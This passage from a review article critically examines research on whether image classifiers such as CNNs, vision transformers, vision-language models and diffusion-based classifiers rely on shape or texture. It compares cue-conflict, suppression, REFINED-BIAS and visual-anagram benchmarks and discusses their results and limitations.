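| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Patch shuffling, 6 × 6 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Patch rotation, 6 × 6 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

Each transformation mainly affects its target, but some are stronger than others. The bilateral filter leaves about half of the measured texture, while shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the measured shape. The perfect texture scores for shuffling and rotation need some caution because Burgert and colleagues capped the texture measurements at 1, which would hide any detail added by the new borders between patches.

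Twenty people then classified the images, with the same timing and noise mask as in the original experiment. Each person saw only one version of each photograph. The next table shows the accuracy of people and some of the networks as a percentage of their accuracy on the unaltered images.

| Observer | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
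| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP ViT | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

(EfficientNet is a CNN, and CLIP learned to match images with their captions.) The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% without local shape. People also lost the most accuracy when local shape was weakened, but kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent bias towards texture and depend mainly on local shape. They suggest that the texture answers in the conflict experiment may also have come from local shape.

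The scoring rule slightly exaggerates the difference between people and the network. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if the network gave the correct category a probability above 0.5. Under the usual rule, which takes the highest-scoring category, the standard ResNet-50 was right on 36% of the images with weakened local shape.

Two further results support their conclusion. When they tested all 1,000 ImageNet categories separately, the network relied more on local shape than on texture in 88% of them. Exceptions included zebras, corn and stone walls, where a surface pattern identifies the object. ResNet-50s trained on satellite and aerial images also lost much more accuracy when the filter smoothed the texture, so the small losses on everyday photographs are not simply due to the method being unable to detect strong reliance on texture.

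However, shuffling also creates a grid of artificial edges, which could confuse a network even if it did not use shape at all. To measure this effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the borders from a shuffled image onto the intact photograph. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the borders alone and 7% with full shuffling. About half of the total loss therefore appeared without moving any patches, though not all of that half is an artefact, because the borders also interrupt some contours.

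Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no transformation isolates a cue perfectly, and that some networks may do better on shuffled images because they were trained on similarly altered ones.

### Comparing removals of equal strength

The unequal strengths matter because a fall in accuracy depends both on how much the network relies on a cue and on how much useful information the transformation destroyed. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that Burgert and colleagues confounded the two. They also show that the shape measurements can mislead, because moving an image sideways by five pixels sharply lowers those scores without making the object harder to recognise.

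They propose comparing transformations that do equal damage to the differences between categories. They describe each image by a fixed set of hand-designed features, without using the networks under test. They then calculate how far apart the categories are compared with the spread of images within each category:

J = (scatter between categories) / (scatter within categories)

Their Semantic Degradation Index is the proportion of this separation that a transformation destroys:

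SDI = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

If J is 2.0 for the original photographs and 1.2 after blurring, the SDI is 1 − 1.2/2.0 = 0.4. A shape distortion with the same SDI would count as equally damaging.

Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to weaken texture and smooth image warping to weaken shape, each at many strengths. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. They conclude that these CNNs rely more on texture, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

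Besides equalizing the damage, Jiang and colleagues replaced patch shuffling with warping, which bends contours without cutting them or creating artificial borders. In a preliminary test that did not match the SDI values, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. ResNet-50, for instance, kept 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after warping. Much of the reversal may therefore come from the new transformations rather than the matching.

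The SDI also depends on which features are used to calculate it. Two transformations that damage hand-designed features equally may differ in how much they damage the information that a person or a CNN could use. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusion holds only for the transformations, networks, images and features they chose.

### Testing shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues' benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, presents one cue at a time and measures sensitivity to each, without putting cues in conflict or removing them. It has 20 categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape (such as hourglass and iPod) and ten that they recognise mainly by texture (such as strawberry and cheetah), with 300 images in each.

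For the shape images, Kim and colleagues separated the object from its background, blurred its interior to suppress texture and drew the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture images, they cut patches from inside the object, so that none included its outline, and rearranged them. They then removed unsuitable images by hand, but the analysis gave similar results without this step.

The score uses the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all the labels. If the correct label for image i has rank rᵢ, then for N images:

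sensitivity = (1/N) × Σᵢ (1/rᵢ)

If the correct labels for three shape images rank first, second and fourth, the shape sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.58. If the correct labels for three texture images rank second, fourth and tenth, the texture sensitivity is (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/10)/3, or about 0.28. The network's accuracy on these texture images would be zero, but reciprocal rank gives partial credit when the correct label ranks below first.

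Kim and colleagues also calculate a preference score, the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of both. In this example it is about 0.67.

They recruited 88 people, 66 to classify the new images and 22 to classify the old conflict images. They measured agreement between people using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Images | Fleiss' kappa | Human accuracy |
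|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict, shape | 0.73 | 78% |
| Cue-conflict, texture | 0.29 | 42% |
| REFINED-BIAS, shape | 0.98 | 99% |
| REFINED-BIAS, texture | 0.80 | 87% |

The new images are clearly easier to recognise, partly because Kim and colleagues chose categories with distinctive shapes or textures and showed each cue without a competing one.

As a check on the scores, the BagNet with 9-pixel patches had a shape sensitivity of 0.05 and a texture sensitivity of 0.72, as one would expect. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, so it recognised the two kinds of image about equally well. This is compatible with its strong preference for texture in the conflict experiment, because a network that can recognise both cues may still classify by one of them when they conflict.

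The benchmarks' results differ most for adversarial training, which uses images with tiny pixel changes designed to mislead the network. Kim and colleagues tested 12 ResNet-50s trained this way. On the conflict images, one of the most strongly trained had a shape bias of 74%, compared with 22% for an ordinary network. On REFINED-BIAS, it was less sensitive than the ordinary network to both shape (0.43 against 0.56) and texture (0.50 against 0.57). Its preference score was also slightly lower (0.46 against 0.50).

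So this network's higher shape bias does not mean that it became better at recognising shapes. The 74% could still be correct, because a network could follow the outline more often in repainted photographs and still become worse at recognising white outlines on black. Kim and colleagues find the conflict result counterintuitive because adversarial training is not meant to change the use of shape, and they count the lack of a significant change on REFINED-BIAS in their benchmark's favour. But a benchmark should help to discover whether adversarial training changes the use of shape.

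The choice of categories also affects the results. On REFINED-BIAS, four kinds of training that should encourage the use of shape all increased the preference score significantly. When Kim and colleagues used categories with less distinctive shapes or textures, none of the four increases was significant, but adversarial training had a significant effect. They see this as a reason to choose distinctive categories, but most objects outside the benchmark are less distinctive. Since the shape and texture images come from different categories, a high preference score may also partly reflect that the shape categories, such as hourglass, are easier to recognise than the texture categories, such as strawberry.

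Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their outlines may not fully capture three-dimensional form. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues note that many tests focus on the outer contour and so leave out the information about shape in shading and shadows.

### The case that texture still comes first

Kayyam (2026) defends the original conclusion in *CNNs Don't See Shape*. He accepts that background texture distorts the conflict experiment, but argues that suppression never removes a cue completely. To compare the two methods under the same conditions, he trained small networks from scratch on 28 × 28 pixel images. Every square was striped and every circle was dotted, so shape or texture alone was enough to solve the task. The shapes varied randomly in size and position, which prevented the location shortcut.

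He then tested the networks on images with the original pairings, images with swapped textures, shapes alone and textures alone. The networks were almost perfect when the cues agreed. When he swapped the textures, accuracy collapsed because the answers followed texture. The networks also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict and suppression tests ranked the cues the same way. Kayyam reports similar results with textured versions of two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

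The experiment is a good answer to the objection that texture has an advantage in conflict images because it also fills the background. Kayyam confined the texture to the object and left the background neutral, and the network still classified the images by texture. The experiment also shows that a network can ignore a perfectly reliable shape cue if a texture cue is available during training.

The result does not show that CNNs favour texture in general, because the two cues may not have been equally easy to learn. In an image 28 pixels wide, a small circle and a small square differ mainly at the corners, while stripes and dots differ across the whole object. In the texture-only test, the texture filled the entire image so that no shape was visible, but this also gave the networks more texture than they had seen in training.

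Kayyam attributes the preference to the architecture of CNNs, whose units respond to small areas and whose pooling steps discard exact positions. His comparison gives only limited support to that explanation, because the networks he tested consistently did better with texture alone than with shape alone, and one of them was a fully connected network without convolutions. When he changed a CNN so that fewer of its units were active at once, it relied less on texture, but the improvement did not carry over to the digits and clothing.

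Hermann and colleagues also provide direct evidence against a fixed architectural limit. They trained CNNs on images with conflicting cues and found that the networks learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. Kayyam replies that changes to the training data alter the behaviour but leave the mechanism intact. He may be right, but neither his conflict test nor his suppression test examines the mechanism.

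### Are small contours shape or texture?

Some of the disagreement is about what the word "shape" means. Kayyam argues in *Position* that researchers have mistaken sensitivity to local contours for an understanding of global shape. Burgert and colleagues count those contours as shape, so they report that CNNs depend on shape.

| Source | How it treats small contours | What it concludes about ImageNet-trained CNNs |
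|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | Part of a texture if they repeat across a region | They favour texture over global shape |
| Burgert and colleagues | Local shape | They rely mainly on local shape |
| Kim and colleagues | Shape if they do not repeat, texture if they do | ResNet-50 is about equally sensitive to both |
| Kayyam | Not evidence of global shape | They favour texture over global shape |

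Part of the conflict between these findings disappears if we treat small contours as a separate category. The standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled large patches, but 28% when they shuffled small ones. It depended much more on intact pieces of an object than on their correct arrangement. This fits both the claim that CNNs make little use of global shape and the success of BagNets, which use pieces about the same size as the smaller patches.

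It is still unknown whether CNNs rely more on small contours or on surface patterns. Burgert and colleagues found a small loss with a filter that preserves strong edges, and Jiang and colleagues found a larger one with Gaussian blur. But blur weakens both small contours and surface patterns, so a large loss from blur doesn't show which the network was using. Answering the question would require images in which researchers can vary each while holding the other constant.

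The preference for texture under conflict also holds, in a weaker form, after the change of vocabulary. On the original images, ResNet-50 mostly names the category of the repainted surface, whether the useful information there is fur, colour or fragments of contour, while people mostly name the category of the outline. The size of this difference depends on the background and on how recognisable the textures are.

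The human results are also a reason not to conclude too much from the shuffling test. People kept 97% of their accuracy when the large patches were shuffled, so by this measure they hardly rely on global shape either. A patch 75 pixels wide can contain a dog's whole face, which is enough to identify the dog without knowing where its legs are. A person or a network may be able to use the overall arrangement but not need it for these photographs.

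## How do architecture and training change the shape bias?

A standard ResNet-50 has a shape bias of about 20%, but changes in training alone have raised the same architecture's score above 90%. The objections in the previous section limit what we can conclude from such a rise, though it still needs an explanation. A network's preference for shape could come from its design, its training images or the way researchers test it.

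### Cropping, blur and noise

Some of the largest effects come from routine details of training. Training programs usually cut a random rectangle out of each photograph and enlarge it before the network receives it. The rectangle can cover as little as 8% of the picture, so a crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur but no outline. Hermann and colleagues suspected that such crops make shape a less reliable guide than texture. When they used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, although its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

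They then altered the colours of half the training images, blurred them or added noise. Each change raised the score a little, and the effects added up. Each row of this table keeps the changes from the rows above it, and all figures are percentages.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 |
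| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 |
| + altering 75% of images | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 |
| + training three times as long | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 |

The final network classifies more often by shape than by texture, although it has the same architecture as the first and was never trained on repainted photographs. Its share of shape answers more than tripled, so its shape bias score did not rise merely because it got worse at recognising textures.

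Changing the training objective, the task a network is trained to perform, can raise its shape bias with little change in how often it gives shape answers. Hermann and colleagues trained one network to tell whether a picture had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, then trained only its final layers on the ImageNet categories. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a network trained in the ordinary way. It gave shape answers only slightly more often than the ordinary network (14.2% against 13.5%), but texture answers much less often (29.8% against 48.2%).

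Another objective, SimCLR, trains a network to represent differently altered copies of a photograph similarly. It gave a shape bias of 37.0%, but ordinary training with the same alterations gave 40.4%. The alterations therefore seem to matter more than the objective. Hermann and colleagues concluded that the training images were the most important factor overall.

### Convolution or attention

A ViT can relate distant parts of an image from its first layer, so it might rely more on whole shapes than a convolutional network does. Early comparisons suggested that it does. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) found a higher shape bias in four ViTs than in a ResNet. All five were trained on the same two image datasets, but the ViTs were larger. When Tuli and colleagues trained one network of each kind further on altered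 images, the shape bias of both rose, but the ResNet's errors became less like people's.

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, compared two models of similar size, ResNet-50, which has 23 million weights, and DeiT-S, a ViT with 22 million. The ViT again had the higher shape bias, but this time the training differed. DeiT-S normally learns from heavily altered images, while their ResNet-50 had learned from ordinary ones, and the table above shows how much such alterations can affect shape bias.

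Their results on Stylized-ImageNet are a somewhat fairer comparison, because they trained DeiT-S on the repainted photographs without further alterations. DeiT-S reached a shape bias of 93%, against 81% for the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on Stylized-ImageNet. But DeiT-S classified only 52.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly.

Hermann and colleagues tested whether attention, the operation that ViTs use to combine information, itself changes the shape bias. They replaced every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention and kept the training settings the same. The shape bias was 20.2% with attention and 23.2% with convolution. But attention in this network covered only a small neighbourhood, so the experiment does not show how the longer range of attention in a ViT affects the shape bias.

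Results from caption-trained CLIP networks suggest that architecture and training interact. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) found in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* that a large CLIP ViT has a shape bias of about 60%, but a CLIP ResNet-50 has one of 21%, no higher than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Learning from captions is therefore not enough to produce a preference for shape. The ViT architecture is not enough either, because further training on ImageNet reduced a CLIP ViT's shape bias from 60% to 32%.

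Size and data are also hard to separate. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) reported that their ViT-22B network had a more human-like shape bias than any earlier model. A version trained on four billion images scored 87%, while a much smaller ViT trained on far fewer images scored 42%. More data does not always increase shape bias. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) point out that a ResNet-50 pretrained on 100 million unlabelled photographs scored 21%.

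Some of the apparent advantage of ViTs may come from their training data. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) compared how well ViTs and CNNs, all trained on the standard ImageNet collection, recognised objects from fragments of their contours. ViTs averaged 31% accuracy and CNNs 32%, which is not a significant difference. This task differs from the conflict test, but ViTs' longer reach across the image should help with it.

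ViTs can learn to use some shape information. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that several recent ViTs use cues such as convexity to separate objects from their backgrounds. This held for networks trained with labels, without labels and with text, so the ability does not depend on one kind of training.

### Convolutional networks with a wider reach

Researchers can also keep convolution but widen its reach through dilation, which spreads out the points that a filter samples. At a dilation of 2, a 3 × 3 filter spans 5 × 5 positions, with gaps between the points it samples.

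Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, applied this idea to max-pooling, a step that keeps only the strongest response in a small window. They widened the pooling windows of ResNeXt-50, a CNN related to ResNet-50, without changing its filters. They also tested a version with dilated convolutions that had been trained on ImageNet in that form. For each of six small image collections, they retrained only the final layer. The accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

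| Images | Standard | Dilated convolutions | Dilated max-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5 | 57.6 | 53.6 |
| Silhouettes | 92.9 | 95.0 | 93.4 |
| Anime faces | 70.8 | 75.1 | 69.2 |
| Traffic signs | 84.7 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Textures | 46.6 | 46.8 | 42.9 |
| Dog breeds | 71.5 | 45.0 | 58.7 |

Dilated convolutions improved accuracy on all four datasets in which shape matters most, but greatly reduced it on dog breeds, which often differ in their coats. This pattern fits a shift from texture towards shape.

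The evidence for dilated max-pooling is weaker. It improved accuracy on only two collections, by 0.5 and 1.7 points, and made the network worse at recognising sketches. Sawada and colleagues interpret the lower accuracy on dog breeds as reduced reliance on texture. But the filters had been trained on ImageNet, which is also the source of the dog photographs, so changing the pooling afterwards may instead have disturbed features that suited those photographs. They measured accuracy rather than shape bias, so their results can't be compared directly with the others.

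### Image generators as classifiers

The highest scores come from systems that were not built to classify images. A text-to-image model produces a picture from a description. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned three such models into classifiers by asking, in effect, which description makes a given picture most probable. If all categories y are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the same answer to this question as to the usual one about an image x:

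the y with the highest p(y | x) = the y with the highest p(x | y)

One of the models, Parti, generates a picture as a sequence of small pieces and can calculate p(x | y) directly. The other two, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. For these, Jaini and colleagues estimated the answer by adding noise to the test image and having the model remove it once for each category, guided by a text such as "A bad photo of a cat". They then compared each reconstruction with the original:

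error(y) = average of w(t) × ‖x − x̂(t, y)‖²

Here x̂(t, y) is the reconstruction for category y from a copy with noise level t, and the double bars denote its distance from the original. The weight w(t) = exp(−7t) is about 0.50 at t = 0.1 and 0.03 at t = 0.5, so lightly noised copies count more. The classifier chooses the category with the smallest error. For an image of a cat with elephant skin, if the error is 0.12 with the text for "cat" and 0.15 with the text for "elephant", the classifier chooses "cat".

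Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%. People averaged 96%, and individuals ranged from 92% to 99%.

Jaini and colleagues suspected that noise explains much of this result, because it hides fine texture more than overall shape. They tested this by training a ResNet-50 on images with the same kind of noise. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57% on clean test images, and to 78% when they also added noise to the test images, so part of the increase to 78% came from the noise in the test. Gavrikov and colleagues saw a similar effect in LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a VLM. Its score rose from 59% to about 90% when they added strong noise to the conflict images without changing the network.

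A diffusion classifier always works from noised copies of an image, so its score may reflect the noising as much as what the model has learned. But noise can't be the whole explanation, since Parti scored 92% without it. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that the three models also differ in size, training data, text processing and image resolution. Imagen received images of only 64 × 64 pixels, a resolution that already removes much of the fine texture.

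### What a prompt can change

In most of the VLMs that Gavrikov and colleagues tested, a vision encoder, often a CLIP ViT, turns the image into features, and a language model uses these features to answer a question. They gave the VLMs the conflict images with the question "Which option best describes the image?" and a lettered list of the 16 categories. The models that followed the instructions all had a shape bias between 53% and 74%, except GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, which had 48%.

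These scores are well above those of ImageNet-trained CNNs, and they seem to come mostly from the encoders rather than the language model. In 11 comparisons between a VLM and its own encoder, the VLM scored lower in six and higher in five. The differences ranged from −9.5 to +7.4 points, and only four were statistically significant.

Gavrikov and colleagues then changed the question, for example to "Identify the primary texture in the image." They also had another language model propose prompts, receive the resulting scores and try again. The shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 varied most. It was 68% with the neutral question and between 49% and 72% with the others, so rewording the question could lower it considerably but hardly raise it. The model's accuracy, counting either the shape or the texture category as correct, stayed about the same.

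If a few words can move the score by 23 points, it is unclear which score describes the network's strategy. The instruction may change the task. "Elephant" is the right answer to a question about the texture of a cat with elephant skin, so a network that gives it may be following the instruction rather than showing a preference. Instructions affect people too. Participants' shape bias fell from 96% to about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore shape. On this view, a strategy belongs to a system performing a particular task, and comparing a network with people is fair only if both receive equivalent instructions.

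Another possibility is to treat the instruction as part of the input. The strategy is then the whole procedure that turns a picture and a question into an answer, and it stays the same when the question changes, just as it does when the picture changes. This fits how these VLMs work, because the encoder processes the picture without access to the question, so different wording changes only what the language model does with the visual features. The features must therefore contain information about both cues, and the score for a neutral question partly reflects how the language model selects between them.

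A network's measured shape bias depends on how it is tested, and even small choices of wording may matter. Jaini and colleagues measured a shape bias of 80% for a CLIP ViT when they described each category with one phrase, and 57% when they combined 80 phrases. Gavrikov and colleagues found about 60% for the same type of network with either method, so the effect of wording depends on other details of the test.

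### Training that imitates infants' eyesight

Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast and almost colourless world, and their sight improves over years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether imitating this gradual improvement during training leads neural networks to use shape more. Each pass through the training images stands for one to four months of life, up to the age of 25. The early images are blurred and grey, and detail and colour increase with simulated age.

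To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, the program splits each image into waves of different widths and strengths and deletes those weaker than a threshold, which falls with simulated age. Strong waves mostly carry the picture's overall layout, while weak ones carry much of its texture.

Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. A version of the new training method chosen to preserve accuracy gave a shape bias of 70% and an accuracy of 65.0%, so shape bias can rise substantially without reducing accuracy. A version chosen for its shape bias reached 90%. The method also raised the shape bias of eight other architectures, including ViTs.

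Lu and colleagues trained networks with each aspect of development alone and in combination to find out which mattered. Contrast alone gave a shape bias of 73%, while blur alone gave 41%, even though earlier work had concentrated on blur. All three aspects together gave 85%. Shuffling the stages weakened the network's preference for shape, so their order has an effect beyond the variety of images.

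They chose their settings through a search that took shape bias into account, which could exaggerate the benefit. But they ran that search on a smaller dataset and used the same settings on ecoset and ImageNet, where the high scores largely held up. Their claim to the strongest reliance on shape reported so far is harder to accept, since Imagen had scored 99% two years earlier. The experiment shows that an early period of poor vision can be enough to make a network prefer shape, but it can't show that children come to prefer shape for this reason.

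### Does a higher score bring robustness?

Mummadi and colleagues disputed Geirhos and colleagues' claim that using shape makes networks more robust. They trained networks on edge maps, which contain outlines but little texture. This raised the networks' shape bias but did not consistently make them more robust to corrupted images.

Gavrikov and Keuper tested the claim more broadly with 48 networks. All were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet by different methods, so differences in architecture could not affect the results. They compared each network's shape bias with its accuracy on ordinary photographs, corrupted images, renditions such as sketches and cartoons, and adversarial images. No single relation between shape bias and accuracy held across these tests.

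Most clearly, networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photographs. Among networks without adversarial training, those with a higher shape bias were better at recognising sketches and other depictions that lack familiar textures, but they were not more robust in general. Adversarially trained networks did best on such depictions and on adversarial images when their shape bias was around 50%.

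Hermann and colleagues had found the opposite among 16 architectures trained with the same settings, where the more accurate networks had a higher shape bias. Both findings can be right, because a better architecture may extract more information about shape without losing texture, while training a fixed architecture to suppress texture removes information that is useful on ordinary photographs.

The results of Jaini and colleagues also show that the two quantities are only loosely related. The accuracies in this table are averages over 17 sets of altered images, including blurred, rotated and noisy ones.

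| Network | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on altered images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 21 | 56 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 78 | 43 |
| ViT-L | 42 | 73 |
| CLIP ViT, 80 phrases | 57 | 71 |
| CLIP ViT, one phrase | 80 | 55 |
| ViT-22B | 87 | 80 |
| Imagen | 99 | 71 |

ViT-L and Imagen are about equally accurate, although their shape biases differ by 57 points. In the ResNet-50 and the CLIP ViT, a much higher shape bias comes with lower accuracy.

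Lu and colleagues report that developmental training made their network much more robust. It was at least twice as accurate as an ordinary network on severely corrupted images, and it also resisted adversarial changes better. They attribute this to the network's use of shape. However, the network had trained on blurred and low-contrast images, which may have prepared it directly for corrupted ones. Training on blurred images helped mainly with blurred test images, as we would expect from this simpler explanation.

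### When very different systems score alike

Several systems now have a shape bias in or near the human range, including Imagen, the DeiT-S trained on repainted photographs and the ResNet-50 with developmental training. They reach their answers differently. Imagen reconstructs the picture once for every category and compares the results, while the other two pass the picture through their layers once. Jaini and colleagues doubt that people recognise objects by removing noise, although they think brains and diffusion models might arrive at similar representations.

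Systems that work quite differently can reach a score of 96%, so that score cannot establish a shared strategy. A low score can still be evidence against one, as it was for the standard ResNet-50.

Other tests can distinguish them. Imagen is much worse than people at recognising rotated objects. Lu and colleagues also used IllusionBench, a set of pictures in which parts of a scene, such as buildings or trees, form a larger abstract shape. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs named the hidden shape in only 14% of these pictures, despite its high shape bias, while their own network named it in 36%.

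Three general-purpose VLMs also did poorly, although the prompt told them to look for a hidden shape. GPT-4o named it in 15% of the pictures, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21% and Llama 4 Scout in 12%. These models are now old, and current ones may do much better. The low result for the ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs suggests that it had learned to follow the outline of a repainted cat without learning to combine separate parts into a shape.

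## Do networks use shape in the way people do?

A network that labels an image of a cat with elephant skin as "cat" must have used the outline, but it may have used only part of it, such as the pointed ears. People are also sensitive to global shape, or configuration, which is how the parts are arranged. They would find it odd if the ears grew out of the cat's feet. In *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) question whether a network that resists a change of texture must be sensitive to configuration.

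Results from the ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs give some reason to doubt that networks use shape as people do. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) estimated which parts of an image most influenced the network's answers, and these were often small, textured fragments rather than the whole object. Baker and colleagues' 2018 test with rearranged silhouettes gave similar evidence, but it used only six images.

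### Animals with the wrong lower half

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, used a larger set of animal silhouettes. They cut each silhouette in two along a horizontal line, flipped the lower half left to right and rejoined the halves. A bear's head might then face left while its legs face right. Nearly all the short contours survive, including those of the ears and claws, but the parts no longer fit together as a bear.

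A system that recognises animals from local contours alone should do about equally well on the original and altered silhouettes, whereas one that depends on configuration should do worse on the altered ones. People did worse on the altered silhouettes but the convolutional networks did not, so Baker and Elder concluded that these networks are insensitive to configuration.

Doshi and colleagues point out that flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes very little, and that plain black silhouettes can hide subtle differences in configuration. The task is also a problem, because "bear" is still the best available answer for a badly assembled bear. A network might represent the wrong arrangement and still give that answer.

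### Two animals from the same pieces

Doshi and colleagues avoided this problem by making pairs of pictures in which rearranging the pieces changes the correct answer. Each picture is a 4 × 4 grid of square pieces. For example, the same 16 pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another.

They made these visual anagrams with a diffusion model, starting from noise. At each step, the model predicts how to make the picture more like a wolf. The program then rearranges the pieces, and the model predicts how to make the result more like an elephant. The program moves the second prediction back into the original arrangement and combines it with the first. After enough steps, the picture looks like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. All the animals have the same black paint texture on a grey background.

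There are 72 pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly:

configural shape score = (pairs with both animals correct) / (all pairs)

Random guessing would score (1/9)² = 1/81, or about 1.2%. A classifier that uses only which pieces are present, not where they are, must give the same answer to both pictures in a pair, so it would score zero even if it named half of the 144 pictures correctly.

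People saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, followed by half a second of visual noise, and chose one of nine icons. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks on the same pictures, and the best came close to the human score. The table gives some of the results.

| Network | Main source of training | Pairs correct, out of 72 | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Labelled photographs | 4 | 6 |
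| ResNet-50 | Labelled photographs | 12 | 17 |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled photographs | 17 | 24 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | Unlabelled images | 44 | 61 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 56 | 78 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | Images with captions | 56 | 78 |

The labelled-photograph ViT and SigLIP are about equally accurate on ImageNet (76% and 75%), so accuracy would not have revealed the difference between them. Shape bias is a better guide, but not a very good one, since it accounted for about 41% of the variation in the configural score across the 86 networks. Training on repainted photographs and adversarial training both greatly raised the shape bias but had little or no effect on the configural score.

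The unusual black texture does not seem to explain the low scores, because networks with low scores could still name single anagram pictures. The small number of pairs is not a serious problem either. Doshi and colleagues later made 1,440 more, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99.

A more serious objection is that moving the pieces creates new contours at the joins, and a network might recognise the elephant from these without using the whole arrangement. Doshi and colleagues reply that BagNets score close to chance even though their patches include the joins. This rules out a strategy based on very small areas. But each piece is 64 pixels wide, so the 33-pixel patches that BagNets use cannot contain a whole piece. A network that combined two or three neighbouring pieces, enough to form a trunk, might do well without representing the whole elephant.

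The test also measures what a network can do when local information is useless, so SigLIP may still identify most ordinary photographs by fur and faces.

### Why some networks do better

Doshi and colleagues credit the high scores mainly to training that links small parts of an image to the whole. In DINOv2's training, one copy of a network receives a small crop of an image and must match the output that a second copy produces for a larger crop. Captions might have a similar effect, because they usually describe the whole picture even when the network sees only part of it. Learning without labels is not enough by itself, since networks that learned to fill in missing pixels did not develop the same sensitivity to configuration.

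This explanation is plausible, but DINOv2 and SigLIP also learned from far more images than a network trained on ImageNet, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

The network's design matters too. To encode where each patch belongs, a standard ViT learns a separate code for each position. Doshi and colleagues also tested ViTs with rotary encoding, which represents the positions of patches relative to one another. When trained with labels, the standard version scored 24% and the rotary version scored 51%. *When Models See Wholes*, a later summary of the work, states that ViTs trained with labels fail the test. That is too strong if a ViT with rotary encoding can solve half the pairs after the same kind of training.

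To find out how DINOv2 solves the anagrams, Doshi and colleagues restricted which patches each patch could draw information from. The score fell sharply when they allowed only patches one or two steps away, especially in the middle layers. It hardly changed when they blocked those neighbours and allowed only more distant patches. DINOv2 therefore needs information from beyond a patch's nearest neighbours, which is good evidence against a purely local strategy. But its patches are 14 pixels wide, so two steps cover only 28 pixels, less than half of one anagram piece. The result does not show that the network combines information from the whole animal.

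### Changing one relation between parts

People seem to represent some arrangements as relations, such as one part being above another. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, describes experiments from 1996 in which John Hummel and Brian Stankiewicz taught people to identify simple objects made of connected lines, then tested them with two kinds of altered object.

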